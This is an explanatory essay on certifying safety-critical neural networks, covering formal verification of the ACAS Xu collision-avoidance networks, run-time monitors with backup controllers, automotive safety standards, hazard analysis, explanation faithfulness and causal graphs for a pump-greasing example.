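Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a version for uncrewed aircraft called ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu can advise a weak turn (1.5° per second) or a strong turn (3° per second) to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course.

Nobody wrote rules for this choice. The developers built a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next situation s′ after any advisory a in any situation s. They also set costs for outcomes such as collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter to fill in a table:

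cost(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest cost available from s′)

Suppose a turn carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 10,000. If the chance of a collision is 0.0003 without a turn and 0.0001 with one, the expected penalties are 3 and 2, so the table advises a turn. (These figures, and others below without a source, are illustrative.) Because P(s′ | s, a) describes what happens after someone follows the advice, the table has a causal justification, but that justification is only as good as the model of encounters behind it. If pilots turned so late that the chance of a collision fell only to 0.00025, the expected penalty for turning would be 3.5, and the aircraft should stay on course.

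The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the memory of a recent flight management computer at 512 megabytes. Developers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

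The networks do not copy the table exactly. In one simulated encounter in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided a near-collision. Other differences could make the network less safe. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out errors in situations that fall between the simulated ones.

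### A proof with two neurons

Formal verification treats the network as a set of equations and searches for any input that breaks a stated property. Take a tiny network that receives the distance x to an intruder in kilometres and calculates a score y for turning:

- h₁ = max(0, x − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, 2x − 5)
- y = 2 − h₁ + h₂

The aircraft turns if y is at least 1. The engineers want it to turn whenever the intruder is within 4 km, so the property is y ≥ 1 for every x from 0 to 4. Tests at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 km give scores of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the network passes all five.

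A solver starts from the three equations, adds 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and the opposite of the property, y < 1, and searches for an x that satisfies them all. The max function, known as a ReLU, makes this difficult because it can either pass a neuron's total on or output zero. Once the solver fixes which case applies to each neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and these can be solved with a standard technique called the simplex method.

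| h₁ | h₂ | Range of x | Score y | Can y be below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 to 1 | 2 | No |
| Active | Zero | 1 to 2.5 | 3 − x | Yes, beyond 2 km |
| Active | Active | 2.5 to 4 | x − 2 | Yes, within 3 km |
| Zero | Active | None | – | No |

The solver can return x = 2.5 as a counterexample. The score there is only 0.5, so the aircraft would not turn. If the engineers lower the threshold for turning to 0.5, the solver finds no violation in any of the four cases. This result is a proof that covers every distance from 0 to 4 km, including those nobody tested.

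An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, which makes 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them. It begins with values that break the max rule for some neurons and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also uses bounds to rule out cases. If the property above covered only distances up to 2 km, 2x − 5 could never exceed −1, so h₂ would have to be zero and the solver could skip the other case. Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split about 10% of the neurons, bounds determined the case for all the rest. However, the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

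### From Reluplex to current tools

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties in 2017. The table paraphrases seven of them. The other three, each checked on a single network, also held.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
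| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

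Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. The researchers found 35 counterexamples to the second but did not repair the networks. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided this was acceptable, which means the property had been too strict.

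Solvers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave 13 tools 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, some of which had originally taken days. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, but some of the questions about it let only a single pixel change. By contrast, an ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters, such as all those with a distant, much slower intruder. Katz and colleagues attributed their failure to settle the strong-turn property partly to the large range of inputs it covers. Difficulty therefore depends on the property as well as the network's size, and a large network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that solvers can answer every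 useful question about it.

The solver can also be wrong. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but a false proof looks like a real one. The organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, award 10 for a right one, and include networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The second-placed tool was "vibe-coded" in two months, mostly by an AI model. An applicant relying on any of these tools would need evidence that its proofs are sound. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so the solver's result and the network's actual output can disagree near a decision boundary.

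Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, considered formal verifiers too slow and too limited for networks that process images. Tools now accept many more kinds of network, but another of their objections still applies. Most proofs about images concern small changes to pixels rather than, for example, a change in brightness, and no one can write "this image contains a runway" as a set of inequalities. Durand and colleagues prefer to estimate the failure rate from tests and surround the network with conventional safety layers. In their example, a runway detector may fail at most once in 10,000 approaches. Under the 3/n rule, showing this would take 30,000 approaches without a failure.

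Darren Cofer of Collins makes a similar distinction in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023). He suggests that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even at level A, partly through formal methods, but that complex vision networks cannot yet.

### One decision and a whole encounter

A network could give turn advice that is defensible each time and still lead the aircraft to collide, for example by alternating between left and right. Genin, Papusha and colleagues list this cumulative effect of decisions among the main challenges in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*.

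One response is to work out where each advisory is safe to give, given what can happen afterwards. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, did this for a simplified system. They then used Reluplex to search for cases where the network gave an advisory outside its safe region, and found thousands.

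Another approach is to follow the encounter to its end. The analyst starts with a set of possible positions, finds every advisory the network could give from them, and calculates everywhere the aircraft could be a moment later. The analyst repeats this until the aircraft have passed each other. If no collision is reachable, every encounter from the starting set is safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) proved this for networks inspired by ACAS X, assuming the aircraft's movements stay within certain bounds. When the bounds were relaxed, some encounters became potentially unsafe. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) applied the approach to five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and the switching between them, and guaranteed safety in every scenario it proposed.

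### A network with no table behind it

Boeing's collision avoidance network learned by trial and error in a simulator rather than by copying a table. Its training included a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft. After it had flown in a controlled test with two real aircraft, researchers examined it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

Cofer reports that, as expected, the network always turned away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. Unexpectedly, Marabou also found encounters in which an intruder approached at exactly the minimum distance and the network did not turn away.

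When the two aircraft fly at equal speeds, their angles determine whether the distance between them is shrinking. The network can turn its aircraft by at most 3° in a second, so to make the test fair, the researchers counted only encounters in which a turn of that size would have stopped the distance from shrinking. They still found failures at every intruder angle they sampled, probably because the simulated training flights seldom reached the angles at which the distance stops shrinking. The network also gave unexpected advice in five of six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach.

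The solver found a problem that the flight test had not revealed, though coming slightly inside 2,000 metres is not a collision and the check covered only the next second. The researchers could define a violation only because they knew from geometry which turn would keep the aircraft apart. For a model that predicts overheating from two hundred sensors, nobody could say which outputs were violations.

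### Correcting the network where it departs from the table

If engineers do have a table, they can correct every error instead of proving selected properties. A safety net is a second, smaller table of corrections:

- Engineers run the network on every point in the original table.
- Wherever its advice differs, they store that point with the right advice.
- In flight, the program looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none.

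Developers can train and test such a network on the same data, because its task is to memorise a finite table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports results for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the original table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
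| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

On a workstation, each system gives its advice in under 50 microseconds on average, and ACAS X needs an update only once a second. After correction, the advice is right at every point in the table.

The saving in memory is less convincing. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need, but their systems are much simpler than ACAS X. The one for turns, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte of advice for each point would give the same advice as the safety nets in less space, about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. Compression would be more useful at full scale, where the researchers estimate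 1.2 billion points for each part of the ACAS Xu table, but they acknowledge that the safety net would also be considerably larger.

The guarantee also covers only the points in the table. In flight, the program uses the nearest point. For turns, the table has consecutive points at 5,000 and 7,000 feet, so an intruder at 5,900 feet is treated as if it were at 5,000. The original ACAS designs interpolate between points and might give different advice. An earlier safety net avoided this gap by dividing the space into 304,000 boxes and using solvers to check each box as a whole, but only for one pair of speeds and one time to closest approach.

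### Where the proof stops

A safety net treats the table as correct, even in an encounter like the one where the network did better by alerting seven seconds earlier. The table is only as good as its model of encounters. In the example with the late pilots, a network that copied the original table perfectly would keep advising a turn that did more harm than good, and a solver would confirm that the copy was perfect.

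Solvers can prove harmful properties just as well as useful ones. A solver might prove, for example, that the chemical plant's model of pressure excursions never gives a severe excursion a higher forecast than a moderate one. The proof would hold for every input, but a manager who followed the model would still cause extra releases.

A property can also express what engineers know about causes. For example, a solver could check across the whole operational design domain that more nights near the sea never lower the corrosion forecast. Ladner and colleagues include properties of this type for a Collins network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components, but only for limited changes around particular inputs. Like tracing, such a proof can pass on only the causal knowledge that the engineers already have.

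### Monitors and backup controllers

Proofs rely on assumptions made before the flight, but a monitor can check what the aircraft is doing during it. If the monitor detects danger, it can hand control to a simpler backup, as in the designs that TR 5469 suggests and the layered defences of a nuclear plant. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes monitors that check the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, or the state of the whole aircraft.

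Collins demonstrated the idea with a network that used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The developers deliberately trained one version only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. Monitors tracked the aircraft using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft before it could leave the runway.

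This works only if the monitor detects the danger while the backup can still prevent it. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 200 feet per second each, and the backup has to move one of them 1,000 feet sideways by turning at 3° per second. The turn takes about 14 seconds. If detection and response take another 5, the monitor has to act when the aircraft are about 7,600 feet apart. If the intruder flies twice as fast, the distance is 11,400 feet. Acting too early can also be dangerous, since an aircraft that stops needlessly on a runway is a hazard. The "slow" command in the Collins design shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates.

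The backup must also be able to fly the aircraft safely from whatever state the network has left it in. Engineers can define the set of states from which the backup will succeed. Every second, the monitor checks whether the aircraft would still be in that set a second later, whatever the network did. If it might not be, the monitor switches to the backup at once. The aircraft then never leaves the set, and engineers can show this without explaining the network.

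This approach still needs a backup that engineers can verify. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its backup has to be another way of avoiding the intruder. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can when position alone is enough to detect the danger. But a monitor that had to judge whether a camera image contained a runway might need a second vision network.

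Finally, the network and its safeguards must not fail from the same cause, as the alarm and the trip with a shared sensor could. If the network makes a dangerous plan in one encounter in 1,000, and the safeguards independently fail one time in 1,000, both fail in one encounter in a million. But if 5% of the dangerous plans come from a false position report that also misleads the monitor, both fail in about one encounter in 20,000. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which the safeguards run independently of the drone's unassured autopilot, but this separation does not protect against a false reading that both use. In Cofer's diagram of the Collins test flights, the intruder's position comes only from ADS-B, the signal in which aircraft broadcast where they are.

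### The monitor's own model

A monitor that has to act before a collision needs a causal model of the hazard. In the timing example, the model is that the aircraft will turn at 3° per second on command and the intruder will fly straight on. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Mark Skoog of NASA describes a ground collision avoidance system that predicts possible escape paths and the future threat before evading. Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, used a model of how accidents happen to identify the limits that safeguards should enforce on a network flying in formation.

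The Collins design predicts where both aircraft will go and compares the network's plan with the backup's. Its developers also tested it with a deliberately defective network. Cofer says in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that these techniques guaranteed the absence of unintended behaviour in a flight demonstration. In earlier slides, he stated the goal more carefully, as keeping the required separation "given assumptions about traffic behavior". If an intruder unexpectedly turned towards the aircraft, the monitor might intervene too late.

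Pilots and engineers understand how aircraft turn, so this model is much easier to check than a neural network. A pressure vessel can also have an easily checked safeguard, a simple trip that monitors the pressure whatever a learned controller does. The turbine adviser that recommends less maintenance is harder to guard. If a worn bearing vibrates for weeks before it fails, a vibration alarm gives the plant time to replace it. But if another part cracks without warning, a monitor would have to predict how long it lasts without maintenance, which the maintenance records could not show.

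## Can causal analysis supply the missing evidence?

Causal analysis can supply some of the evidence that tests, proofs and monitors leave out, but the term covers three kinds of work. Safety engineers use it to explain what causes an ML component to fail. Researchers use it to find out what a trained model responds to. Developers can also build a component on a model of what causes what in the plant. Only a causal model of the plant can directly answer questions such as how long a turbine part will last without maintenance.

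### How a component comes to fail

The car industry has written this kind of analysis into its standards. ISO 26262, its version of IEC 61508, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a car can also be dangerous when nothing is broken, and ISO (2022) addressed this in ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard describes such events as a chain:

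- A triggering condition, such as an unusual viewing angle, makes the sign look like a vehicle.
- It exposes a functional insufficiency, here the system's limited accuracy.
- The system gives a wrong output: a vehicle that is not there.
- The car behaves hazardously by braking hard.
- Harm follows if, for example, the next driver is too close to stop.

A functional insufficiency can also be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed. Sometimes harm requires two insufficiencies. For example, a highway assistant may steer wrongly in one condition, but an attentive driver would correct it. A camera is supposed to detect when the driver is not watching, so harm also requires a second condition that makes the camera fail to detect this.

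ISO 21448 is more useful for organising an investigation than for deciding when it is complete. Tambon and colleagues noted in 2021 that the earlier edition set no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) still finds no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

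### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) extends the chain back into the model's development. Limits in the training data or the network's design leave a weakness in the model. When a triggering condition exposes that weakness, the model gives a wrong output. If later processing does not correct the output, the system acts unsafely. Burton defines four categories of evidence, which the table applies to an illustrative pedestrian detector.

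| Evidence | Part of the chain | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | All of it | How often the whole system fails to detect a pedestrian in time |
| Tests for particular weaknesses | Triggering condition to wrong output | How often the network misses pedestrians when the sun is low |
| Measures during operation | Wrong output to unsafe action | How many of those misses a comparison with radar catches |
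| Measures during design | Cause to weakness | Whether adding low-sun images to the training data reduces the misses |

Suppose the sun is low in 2% of encounters, the network misses 10% of pedestrians in low sun, and the radar check catches 80% of those misses. Both would then miss the pedestrian in 0.04% of encounters (0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004). If engineers tested 300 encounters in low sun, as they could test 300 simulated fires for the learned trip, they would see about 30 misses by the network and could check whether the radar caught each one. They would also learn which link to improve.

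The calculation covers only the conditions that someone has listed. Burton accepts that the overall conclusion remains an inference and wants to make the "leap of faith" in it as small as possible. He also asks researchers to show that the properties they measure correlate with real failures. For certain missed objects, there may be no effective check during operation, so the developer has to prevent the misses during design.

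Burton proposed that two standards then in preparation, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469, refer to such a causal model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024), extends ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles and includes a causal model, which it uses to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. It gives no detailed requirements for an acceptable product, because AI has too many uses and changes too fast, so developers have to build an argument for each project.

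*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. It says nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. The conversion is probably easier for simpler components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge, a task similar to that of a soft sensor in a chemical plant. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. Work on a companion report about its use began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

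These causal models describe how a component produces wrong outputs. The turbine adviser's forecasts could be right for every bearing in the records, so an engineer who looked only for wrong outputs would find none to trace. An engineer could still find the problem with this method by listing "the plant stops greasing this bearing" as a triggering condition.

### Hazard analysis of the whole control loop

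Nancy Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) makes it easier to think of that condition. STPA treats accidents as failures to control a system, which can happen even when every component works. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask four questions:

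- Would it be dangerous not to take the action?
- Would it be dangerous to take it?
- Would it be dangerous too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Would it be dangerous to stop it too soon or continue it too long?

Finally, they look for reasons why each dangerous case could arise and write requirements to prevent it.

The turbine adviser can recommend "skip this month's greasing", which is dangerous if the bearing is healthy because it is greased. An analyst who asked why the adviser might recommend this could trace the feedback to the maintenance records and would find few ungreased bearings there. But this works only if the diagram shows where the training data came from.

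Most published STPA analyses leave out the system's development. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers, and their table lists only two that covered development as well as operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds data preparation, training and the layers inside a network to the diagram. They compared it with ordinary STPA on an emergency braking system, mainly on how much of the system each diagram covered. A larger diagram gives analysts more to examine, but the comparison does not show that the extra findings would prevent accidents. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

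### Changing the conditions in a simulator

Researchers can learn what a trained model responds to by changing one condition in a simulator and keeping the rest fixed. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) combined this method with STPA for a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. They divided the drone's mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, then varied the wind while it flew around a tree.

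| Wind speed (m/s) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Because the researchers set the wind themselves, the results are good evidence that wind causes failures in the simulator. The evidence is much weaker for their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s around obstacles like those in training. The baseline test had 20 flights, and even if all 20 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. In still air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, and breaking that minimum is the first hazard on the researchers' list.

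The researchers planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds but do not report the results. They acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but have little causal understanding of the network's decisions. A regulator could still use such tests to set a wind limit, given many more flights and evidence that the simulated wind behaves like real wind.

### Counterfactual explanations and feature attributions

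A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For the model that predicts overheating batches, it might say that the alarm would not have sounded if the feed rate had been 4 litres a minute instead of 5. Anyone can check this by entering 4 and running the model again.

However, the statement is about the model, not about whether the batch would have stayed cool. If an operator lowers the feed rate, the temperature and pressure change too, so the model's other inputs will not stay at the values used in the explanation.

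A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, make these numbers add up to the difference between the current output and an average or reference output. Attributions built this way can mislead anyone who wants to know what happens if an input changes.

Suppose a model's alarm score depends only on temperature. The score averages 0.2, peaks at 95°C and is 0.6 at 100°C. The attribution to temperature at 100°C must be 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. Further heating lowers the score, so the positive attribution does not mean that more heat raises it. The attribution would be zero at any temperature where the score equalled its average, however steeply the score was changing there.

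*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. For models as flexible as typical neural networks, a user who sees only such attributions cannot be sure of predicting better than chance whether raising an input raises the output. The proof covers the worst case, so attributions may work well on a particular model, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. It suggests that users define the question precisely and then run the model many times with changed inputs. For the alarm score, a single run at 101°C would give the answer.

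### How faithful are the explanations?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured the faithfulness of explanations from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. The paper used several models that performed about equally well on each of two datasets.

| Data | Method | Rank agreement with the model's behaviour (random is about 0) | Violations of the faithfulness test |
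|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | SHAP | 0.63 | 6% |
| House prices | LIME | 0.71 | 6% |
| Wine quality | SHAP | 0.29 | 26% |
| Wine quality | LIME | 0.31 | 20% |

Both methods did far better than chance, but much worse on the wine data, which consist of 11 correlated chemical measurements. Sensor readings from a process plant are also strongly correlated, so the wine results are probably the better guide to how these methods would perform there.

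*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of directly changing 116 internal features of a model. The scores correlated modestly with how much each feature mattered (0.26 and 0.28 in two settings). They showed no significant agreement with the direction of the effect, which is what an engineer most needs to know when deciding whether to raise or lower something.

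Faithfulness is itself difficult to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an alarm score is 0.6 if either of two temperature sensors reads high, plus 0.4 if the pressure is rising. Both sensors read high and the pressure is rising, so the score is 1. One explanation names the first temperature sensor and another names the pressure.

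| Measure | First temperature sensor | Rising pressure | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the score if only this input remains | 0.6 | 0.4 | Temperature |
| Comprehensiveness: the drop in the score if this input is removed | 0 | 0.4 | Pressure |

Removing the first temperature sensor changes nothing because the second one still reads high. Safety systems often have duplicate sensors, so a developer could easily get either result by choosing which measure to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice has to be justified by the explanation's purpose. An investigator needs sufficiency to find out whether one faulty sensor could have caused the alarm, and comprehensiveness to find out whether repairing that sensor would have prevented it.

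Some measures are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that one of them checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, which SHAP guarantees by design. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a more informative check, in which the explanation method is tried on a transparent model, such as a decision tree, where the reasons for each output are already known. A method that fails this check is unlikely to be reliable on a neural network, though passing does not prove that it will be.

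### Looking inside a runway detector

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) examines a network's internal features directly to find out whether the network relies on the runway or on the style of the images, such as haze and colour. The network finds the corners of a runway in an image, which other software can use to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

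The training images came from two flight simulators and two satellite image sources. The researchers broke the network's internal signals into 512 simpler features. They classed a feature as content if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and as style otherwise. The network's final step, which locates the corners, put almost all its weight on content features.

They also built a monitor that checks whether the network has found enough relevant features in an image. It used only 34 of the 512 features and reached an AUC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset. Such a monitor could reject an image that is within the operational design domain but that the network has failed to interpret.

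This is useful evidence for EASA's learning assurance, but the classification can miss a spurious correlation. If an access road appeared beside the runway in all four image sources, the network could rely on the road and the researchers would count it as content. Removing the road from some simulated images would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to run that test.

### A causal graph for a pump

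A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose a plant has 2,000 pumps and wants to know whether it can stop greasing their bearings. Its engineers draw this graph:

- load → greasing
- greasing → dry bearing → failure
- load → failure

Mechanics grease heavily loaded pumps more often, and heavy loads also make pumps fail. Greasing works by keeping the bearing from running dry. The table shows one month of illustrative records.

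| Load | Greased | Failed | Not greased | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 800 | 96 (12%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Light | 200 | 6 (3%) | 800 | 56 (7%) |
| All pumps | 1,000 | 102 (10.2%) | 1,000 | 96 (9.6%) |

Overall, greased pumps failed slightly more often. Load is a confounder, so the engineers apply the adjustment formula from the pressure-excursion example, with load in place of severity:

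- P(failure | do(grease)) = 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 7.5%
- P(failure | do(not grease)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 13.5%

Greasing therefore prevents almost half of the failures.

The graph also shows which variable to leave out. Suppose bearings run dry in 10% of greased pumps and 50% of ungreased ones, whatever the load. Heavily loaded pumps fail 30% of the time if they run dry and 10% if they do not. For lightly loaded pumps, the figures are 12% and 2%. These numbers produce the table above. But if the engineers compare pumps with the same load and dryness, greased and ungreased pumps fail equally often, because the comparison holds dryness fixed, and dryness is what greasing changes.

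A developer who gave a network all three inputs could therefore get excellent predictions and still conclude that greasing has no effect. The engineers should adjust for load, which influences the decision to grease, but not for dryness, which greasing affects.

Larger graphs can be harder to read. When the graph allows it, researchers use a set of rules called the do-calculus to turn a question about an action into one they can answer from records. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) applies this method to safety analysis.

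### What if the graph is wrong?

Records can test only part of a graph. The pump graph has no arrow from load to dryness, so greased pumps should run dry equally often under heavy and light loads. If they don't, the graph is missing something. But the records can't reveal every unrecorded cause. Mechanics might skip pumps in cramped spaces, for example, where pumps also run hot and fail more often. Greasing would then look more effective than it is.

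Engineers can at least calculate how strong such a cause would have to be. Among heavily loaded pumps, the ungreased ones failed 20/12 = 1.67 times as often. To explain that whole difference, cramped spaces would have to be at least 1.67 times as common among the ungreased pumps and multiply the risk of failure by at least 1.67. Jerome Cornfield and other statisticians used this reasoning in 1959 to defend the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In a plant, engineers can check the first condition by counting the cramped pumps.

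Test scores also depend on assumptions that records can't confirm. A causal graph has the advantage that an assessor can dispute its assumptions one arrow at a time.

### Can software find the graph?

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a graph from the data, usually by checking which variables are independent of each other. Several graphs can fit equally well. If vibration and temperature are related only through wear, the data fit all three of these:

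- vibration → wear → temperature
- temperature → wear → vibration
- vibration ← wear → temperature

Repairing the wear would lower the temperature in the first graph, the vibration in the second, and both in the third. Ordinary records may not distinguish the three graphs.

Hidden variables make this worse. If the pump records did not include load or dryness, the two groups' failure rates would be 10.2% and 9.6%. With 1,000 pumps in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, so an algorithm would probably draw no arrow between greasing and failure.

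This is a strong reason not to accept a discovered graph as safety evidence by itself. But plant engineers rarely have to start from data alone, since they already have piping diagrams, control logic and fault trees. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) treats fault trees as causal models, so an analyst can set an event, such as a sensor failure, to true or false and work out what follows. Engineers can then use discovery software to look for causal links they have missed, and check them with small experiments, such as delaying greasing on randomly chosen pumps whose failure would do no harm.

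### Graphs for images

Causal graphs seem much less useful for vision. The runway network receives images of 224 × 224 pixels, and nobody could draw a meaningful graph of how 50,176 pixels affect one another.

Engineers can draw a causal graph at a higher level, though. The runway, the haze and the camera lens produce the image, the network turns it into the positions of the runway's corners, and other software turns those into the aircraft's position. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) uses a causal model of this general kind to diagnose faults in a robot's perception. Such a graph can help engineers decide which conditions to vary in a test, although it does not explain the network's internal calculations. The runway network needs a graph less than a system that gives advice does, because it only detects.

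### What a standard could ask for

Several researchers have proposed requirements that a standard could adopt. The table applies some of them to a model that advises on greasing pumps.

| Requirement | Proposed by | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Trace failures through a causal model | Burton | List conditions that could make the advice wrong, and test each one |
| Include data and training in the hazard analysis | Qi and colleagues | Find out how mechanics chose which pumps to grease |
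| Define the question, then query the model directly | Bilodeau and colleagues | Change "greased" to "not greased" and compare the forecasts |
| Justify the measure of faithfulness | Shanklin and colleagues | Explain how the measure deals with duplicate sensors |

*Explainable AI* (2026) also proposes checking a model's explanations against physical laws, testing whether they stay stable under unusual conditions, and treating inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a single certificate for both the prediction and its explanation, because the prediction can remain reliable after the explanation stops being faithful.

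Regulators could ask for the hazard analysis now, since engineers already use STPA, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of it. Certifying explanations is less practical while measures of faithfulness give conflicting results. A standard could begin by requiring developers to report which measure they used and why.

None of the four requirements in the table would produce the 7.5% and 13.5% figures for the pumps. Even the direct query would show no effect of greasing if the model also received dryness as an input. To get those figures, a standard would have to require a causal graph whenever a model's output changes what people do. For the pumps, the developer could meet that requirement in a page or two containing a graph with four variables and four arrows, a reason for each missing arrow, and a count of the heavily loaded pumps that nobody greased.
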